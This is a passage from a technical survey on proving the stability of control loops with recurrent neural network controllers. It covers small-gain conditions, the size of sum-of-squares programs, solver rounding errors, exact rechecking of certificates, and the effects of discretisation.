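A small-gain condition is one way to prove that the closed loop is stable from separate properties of the plant and the controller. The gain of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If the plant and the controller are each stable and the product of their gains is below 1, any disturbance shrinks as it travels around the loop. For the plant $x^+ = 0.8x + u$, a command of size 1 can push the state up to 5, so the condition requires a controller gain below 0.2. For a one-cell LSTM without offsets, with gate inputs up to 1 and a recurrent weight of 0.3, the ISS argument with $\bar o$ included bounds the gain by 4.9 times the product of the input and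 output weights. To meet the condition with this bound, that product must be below about 0.04, which leaves the controller with very little effect on the plant.

The small-gain condition never holds for the double integrator, whose gain is infinite because a constant push moves the mass without limit. The condition also ignores the direction of the command, so it treats braking and accelerating alike. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) gives an incremental small-gain condition as an LMI, alongside an alternative based on dissipation, a form of energy accounting. The size of the small-gain LMI depends on the plant and the width of the network's last layer, but not on the network's depth. *Contracting Neural Networks* keeps the gain small by design, using an integral controller that acts slowly compared with the network.

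The other way is to find a Lyapunov function of the closed-loop state. For the double integrator with a command that is linear in the memory, this function cannot be the sum of a function of the plant's state and a function of the cell's state, even though the 2-by-2 matrix already supplies the second. When the memory is zero, the command is zero, so the plant's function would have to decrease while the mass drifts uncontrolled, and no function can do that. The joint function therefore needs terms that mix the plant's state with the memory, and finding them requires the kind of search that the cell conditions were meant to avoid.

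Most of the LSTM results above concern networks that model the plant, while a separate algorithm chooses the commands. Requiring ISS of such a model makes sense if the plant is stable, but Yoshihara and colleagues warn that it can be counterproductive otherwise. For example, an ISS network can't model the double integrator over long runs, because its predicted position would stay bounded under a constant push. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) comes closer to the control problem by analysing whole loops in which a gated recurrent network serves as a virtual sensor, estimating a quantity that no instrument measures.

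## How large, how tight and how trustworthy the certificates are

### Counting the variables

Unlike the conditions on the LSTM cell, finding a joint Lyapunov function for the plant and the memory requires a semidefinite program that grows quickly with the number of cells. Each JANET cell adds three variables to a sum-of-squares program, one for its memory and two for its $\tanh$ outputs. With two plant states, $n$ cells give $N = 2 + 3n$ variables.

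With a quadratic $V$ and a linear plant, the program's main polynomial has degree four, so the solver needs all $(N+1)(N+2)/2$ monomials up to degree two, and the unknown matrix $Q$ has one row for each. Matching coefficients gives one equation for every monomial up to degree four.

| | 10 cells | 128 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 32 | 386 |
| Monomials up to degree two | 561 | 75,078 |
| Distinct entries of $Q$ | 157,641 | 2.8 billion |
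| Equations | 58,905 | 949 million |

A single copy of $Q$ for 128 cells takes 45 gigabytes in double precision. Shen used 128 units in the classification tests, but the networks with reported certificates had ten and eight units. A standard LSTM needs seven variables per unit, two for its memory and five for its nonlinear functions. Ten units give 72 variables and 2,701 monomials.

The constraints on the gates add unknowns. Method I bounds each nonlinearity with four static constraints and one integral constraint. Shen counts at least one multiplier per constraint, which makes at least 100 for ten cells. Method II describes each nonlinearity exactly with one equation and one inequality. Only the inequality needs a multiplier, so ten cells need 20. But the main matrix is the same size in both methods because both programs use the same variables.

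The examples don't demonstrate Shen's claim that Method II works at a much larger scale than Method I. The satellite loop for Method II has 30 variables, from eight cells and six plant states, while the double-integrator loop for Method I has 32.

### What sparsity and sampling can save

Because each forget gate multiplies only its own cell's memory and candidate, the next state is a linear combination of the plant states, the cells, the candidate outputs and two products per cell. If the multipliers introduce no other products, the program needs only these expressions and the forget-gate outputs, which total $2 + 5n$ for $n$ cells, or 52 for ten cells and 642 for 128. But with fewer multipliers, the solver is less likely to find a certificate. The usual term that restricts the proof to $V \le \rho$ would also bring back every product of two closed-loop states, so the proof would have to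 use local sectors to restrict the region instead.

Method II's sampling reduces computation differently, by removing the multiplier for the equation that defines where $V$ stays constant, along with many high-degree monomials. Shen tested this on a two-link arm with one motor, four states and a $V$ of degree six. The matrix shrank from 495 rows to 70, and the time fell from 218 seconds to 0.33. A cart balancing nine pendulum links, with 29 variables and a 465-row matrix, took 723 seconds. The largest system Shen reports has 22 physical states but 32 variables, because the method counts the sine and cosine of each angle separately. The double integrator with ten JANET cells also has 32 variables.

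However, the arm's program used too few samples for a proof. Both sides of its equation are polynomials of degree eight in four variables, which have 495 coefficients. A single equation, also of degree eight, defines the variety, so 494 monomials remain independent on it. The rank test for enough samples therefore needs at least 494, and Shen lists 118. Even if symmetry removed all the odd-degree monomials, 294 would remain. The two sides can therefore agree at every sample and differ elsewhere, so the computed $\rho$ may be too large.

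With 494 samples, the matrix would still have 70 rows, and the program would have about a tenth as many equations as the version with multipliers. Sampling would save much less for a JANET loop. With ten cells, the variety's equations remove only 21 of the 58,905 monomials, so a valid program would need about 58,900 samples.

### Comparing a region with simulations

Simulation gives a rough measure of how much of the true region of attraction a certificate covers. The engineer simulates the system from many sampled starting states and compares the outcomes with the certified region. The certificate misses any states outside the region that converge. If a state just outside the boundary diverges, no valid certificate could extend much further in that direction. A state inside the region that diverges refutes the certificate, at least for the simulated model.

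For a controller with memory, the comparison between the certified and true regions usually covers only the slice where the memory is zero, as in Shen's plot for the double integrator. A slice can look tight even if the whole region isn't. For example, if the true region were a twelve-dimensional cube, matching the dimension of the double-integrator loop, and the certificate were the largest ball inside it, the ball would cover 79% of a two-dimensional slice through the centre but only 0.03% of the whole cube. Because the memory is zero everywhere in the slice, the plot also doesn't show how well the loop recovers after a disturbance has changed the memory.

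### What a failed search leaves open

Korda notes that a failed search for a certificate doesn't show that the loop is unstable. Sometimes the cause is only numerical. When Detailleur and colleagues enlarged a region step by step in a test, the solver reported the last program infeasible because of its numerical tolerance.

The chosen form of $V$ can also be too simple. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a known example in continuous time:

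$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + x_1x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2.$$

Every trajectory converges to zero, but no polynomial Lyapunov function $V$ can prove this for the whole plane. If the system starts at $(1, k)$ with $k > 1$, $x_1$ grows until $x_2$ has fallen to 1, when $x_1 = e^{k-1}/k$. From $(1, 10)$, the state passes through about $(810, 1)$. The value of a polynomial $V$ at the starting point grows at most like a power of $k$, but its value at the later point grows exponentially in $k$, because a global Lyapunov function must increase without limit away from zero. For large $k$, $V$ would have to rise along the trajectory, which a Lyapunov function cannot do. The function $\ln(1+x_1^2) + x_2^2$ proves convergence on the whole plane, and a polynomial can be enough on a bounded region.

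Yarbrough and colleagues use a ReLU network as $V$ for this system. Their verifier splits the state space into regions where $V$ is affine, then checks each region against the exact dynamics. One candidate with eight neurons failed in 10 of its 16 regions. The system itself was stable, but the failures refuted this candidate, which then needed more training.

Complexity theory suggests that no efficient method can avoid all such failures. Detailleur and colleagues cite a hardness result that, even for a loop with a single neuron, no algorithm can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. A single ReLU gives a linear plant two possible update rules, which the loop can apply in up to $2^k$ different sequences over $k$ steps.

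Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake (2012) proved in *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* that deciding whether a polynomial system, typically of degree three, has a Lyapunov function $V$ is NP-hard even when $V$ must be quadratic. Semidefinite programs of a fixed degree can be solved to a given accuracy in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, they must miss some of the quadratic Lyapunov functions that exist.

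Safety proofs are similarly limited. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for ReLU controllers, even with a trivial plant and a single starting state.

### Rounding errors in the solver

A positive answer from a semidefinite solver also needs checking, because the solver works with rounded numbers and stops once the constraints hold to within a tolerance. For a polynomial $p$ and a vector of monomials $m$, it returns a matrix $Q$ for which

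$$p = m^\top Q\,m + r,$$

where $r$ is a small leftover polynomial. The proof is valid if $Q$ has enough margin to absorb $r$. If no coefficient of $r$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ and $m$ has $M$ monomials, it is enough for the smallest eigenvalue of $Q$ to be at least $M\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, that means 0.0006 for ten JANET cells and 0.075 for 128, so larger programs need more margin.

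Maximising the region tends to remove this margin, because at the largest feasible $\rho$ some constraint is about to fail. In the earlier example $x^4 - x^2 + 1$, $q$ had to lie between $-1$ and $-\tfrac12$. We can round a solver output of $-0.7499998$ to $-\tfrac34$ and get an exact proof, but an output of $-1.0000003$ gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue. In a stability program, the engineer can often recover some margin by reducing $\rho$ slightly and solving again.

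Detailleur and colleagues solved their programs to a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The matrix they print for the mass on a spring has a zero in its first diagonal entry and nonzero numbers beside it, which a positive semidefinite matrix can't have. For $x_2 = 0$ and small $x_1$, the printed function is approximately

$$V = 1.8\times10^{-7}\,x_1 + 1290\,x_1^2,$$

which is negative for $x_1$ between $-1.4\times10^{-10}$ and 0. The error is probably harmless, and deleting the small entries makes $V$ positive again. But someone would then have to check that the corrected $V$ still decreases.

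### Rechecking a certificate

One way to recheck a sum-of-squares certificate is to replace the entries of $Q$ with nearby fractions and adjust them until all coefficients match exactly. Factorising the new matrix in exact arithmetic then shows whether it is positive semidefinite. A satisfiability solver (SMT solver) searches for a state that violates the required inequality, and proves the inequality if it can show that no such state exists. Some of these solvers may report a violation when a state only comes close to violating the inequality, so such a report doesn't show whether the inequality holds. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a written proof step by step with a small trusted program.

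In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose a certificate and, for systems with inputs, a controller. SMT solvers checked most of the conditions, and the language model wrote Lean proofs for the rest. They verified 81 of 105 benchmark systems this way. They also rechecked certificates from five existing tools under the exact conditions. Of 19 systems that at least one tool had verified by its own standard, 11 passed. For the tool that used sums of squares in floating-point arithmetic, three of seven certificates passed. The other four may still be valid, because the check counted inconclusive results as failures.

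To compare the two kinds of checker, Cao and colleagues ran each one separately on the 81 verified certificates.

| Checker | Polynomial systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers alone | 41 of 41 | 18 of 40 |
| Lean alone | 30 of 41 | 34 of 40 |
| Both | 41 of 41 | 40 of 40 |

On the benchmark, SMT solvers took an average of 4 seconds for each certificate they verified, and Lean took 579 seconds. These times favour algebraic sigmoids over $\tanh$, because exact descriptions of algebraic sigmoids keep every condition polynomial. However, the benchmark's controllers have no memory, and the systems built for it have only five to ten state variables. A loop with ten JANET cells and the double integrator has twelve state variables, plus 20 gate outputs.

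An exact recheck would also show whether Shen's double-integrator ellipse depends on constraints missing from the thesis or on the solver's tolerance.

### From the model to the plant

Even an exact proof applies only to the equations given to the verifier. If the uncertainty is in a known parameter, the proof can cover a range of values. Shen did this for a car following a curved path. The controller was designed for a curvature of 1, but the certificate covers any curvature from 0.8 to 1.2, even if it changes during the drive. The method uses the same $V$ to find a region for each of the two extremes and keeps the smaller region. This works in continuous time because the rate of change of $V$ is linear in the curvature.

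Shen warns that the argument doesn't generally carry over to discrete time, where $V(s^+)$ isn't linear in the uncertain term. But the conclusion still holds if $V$ is quadratic and the uncertain term enters $s^+$ linearly, because $V(s^+)$ is then convex in that term and is largest at one of the extremes.

Converting a continuous plant to time steps can change whether it is stable. Detailleur and colleagues model the mass on a spring by the backward Euler method, $x^+ = x + hf(x^+, u^+)$, with steps of $h = 0.05$ seconds. For an undamped oscillator with frequency $\omega$, this method multiplies the amplitude by $1/\sqrt{1+\omega^2h^2}$ at every step. With their mass and spring but no damping, the amplitude would fall by about 1.2% per second. One could therefore prove that the model comes to rest even though the real undamped oscillator would swing forever. Their plant has real damping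 and a controller as well, so it probably does come to rest. The forward Euler method, which Shen used for the satellite, makes an undamped oscillation grow instead.

When a proof uses a trained network as its model of the plant, the engineer also needs a bound on the network's prediction error. Suppose the proof shows that the model $x^+ = 0.8x$ converges, and the true plant differs from the model's prediction by at most 0.05 at every step. The plant will then settle within 0.25 of its target but may never reach it. A proof that the plant converges needs an error bound that shrinks with the state, such as $0.1|x|$. The bound must also hold throughout the certified region, which a small average error on test data doesn't guarantee.

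### The approaches side by side

The approaches prove different properties, so the largest cases in the table can't be used to rank them. "Unlimited" means the proof covers all future steps.

| Approach | Horizon | Activation | Retraining | Property proved | Largest demonstrated case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling | Fixed | ReLU | No | Safety at a given step | 2 layers of 32 units, 10 steps |
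| Unrolling with linear bounds | Fixed | Sigmoid and tanh | No | Robust classification | 4 layers of 256 LSTM units, no plant |
| Inductive invariants | Unlimited | ReLU | No | Safety | 2 layers of 16 units with a cart and pole |
| Extracted finite-state controller | Unlimited | Any | A table replaces the network | Probability of reaching a goal | 3 memory nodes, about 520,000 plant states |
| Method I | Unlimited | tanh | No | Convergence from a region | 10 JANET cells, 2 plant states (validity in doubt) |
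| Method II | Unlimited | Algebraic sigmoid | Yes, if trained with tanh | Convergence from a region | 8 cells, 6 plant states (validity in doubt) |
| Certificate enforced during training | Unlimited | tanh, without gates | Yes | Convergence from every start | 16 memory numbers, 16 units |
| Learned $V$ with a neural observer | Unlimited | Several, without gates | Yes | Convergence from a region | 8 closed-loop states |
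| Conditions on the LSTM cell | Unlimited | Sigmoid and tanh | Usually | Fading memory, without the plant | 3-layer LSTM model of an oven |
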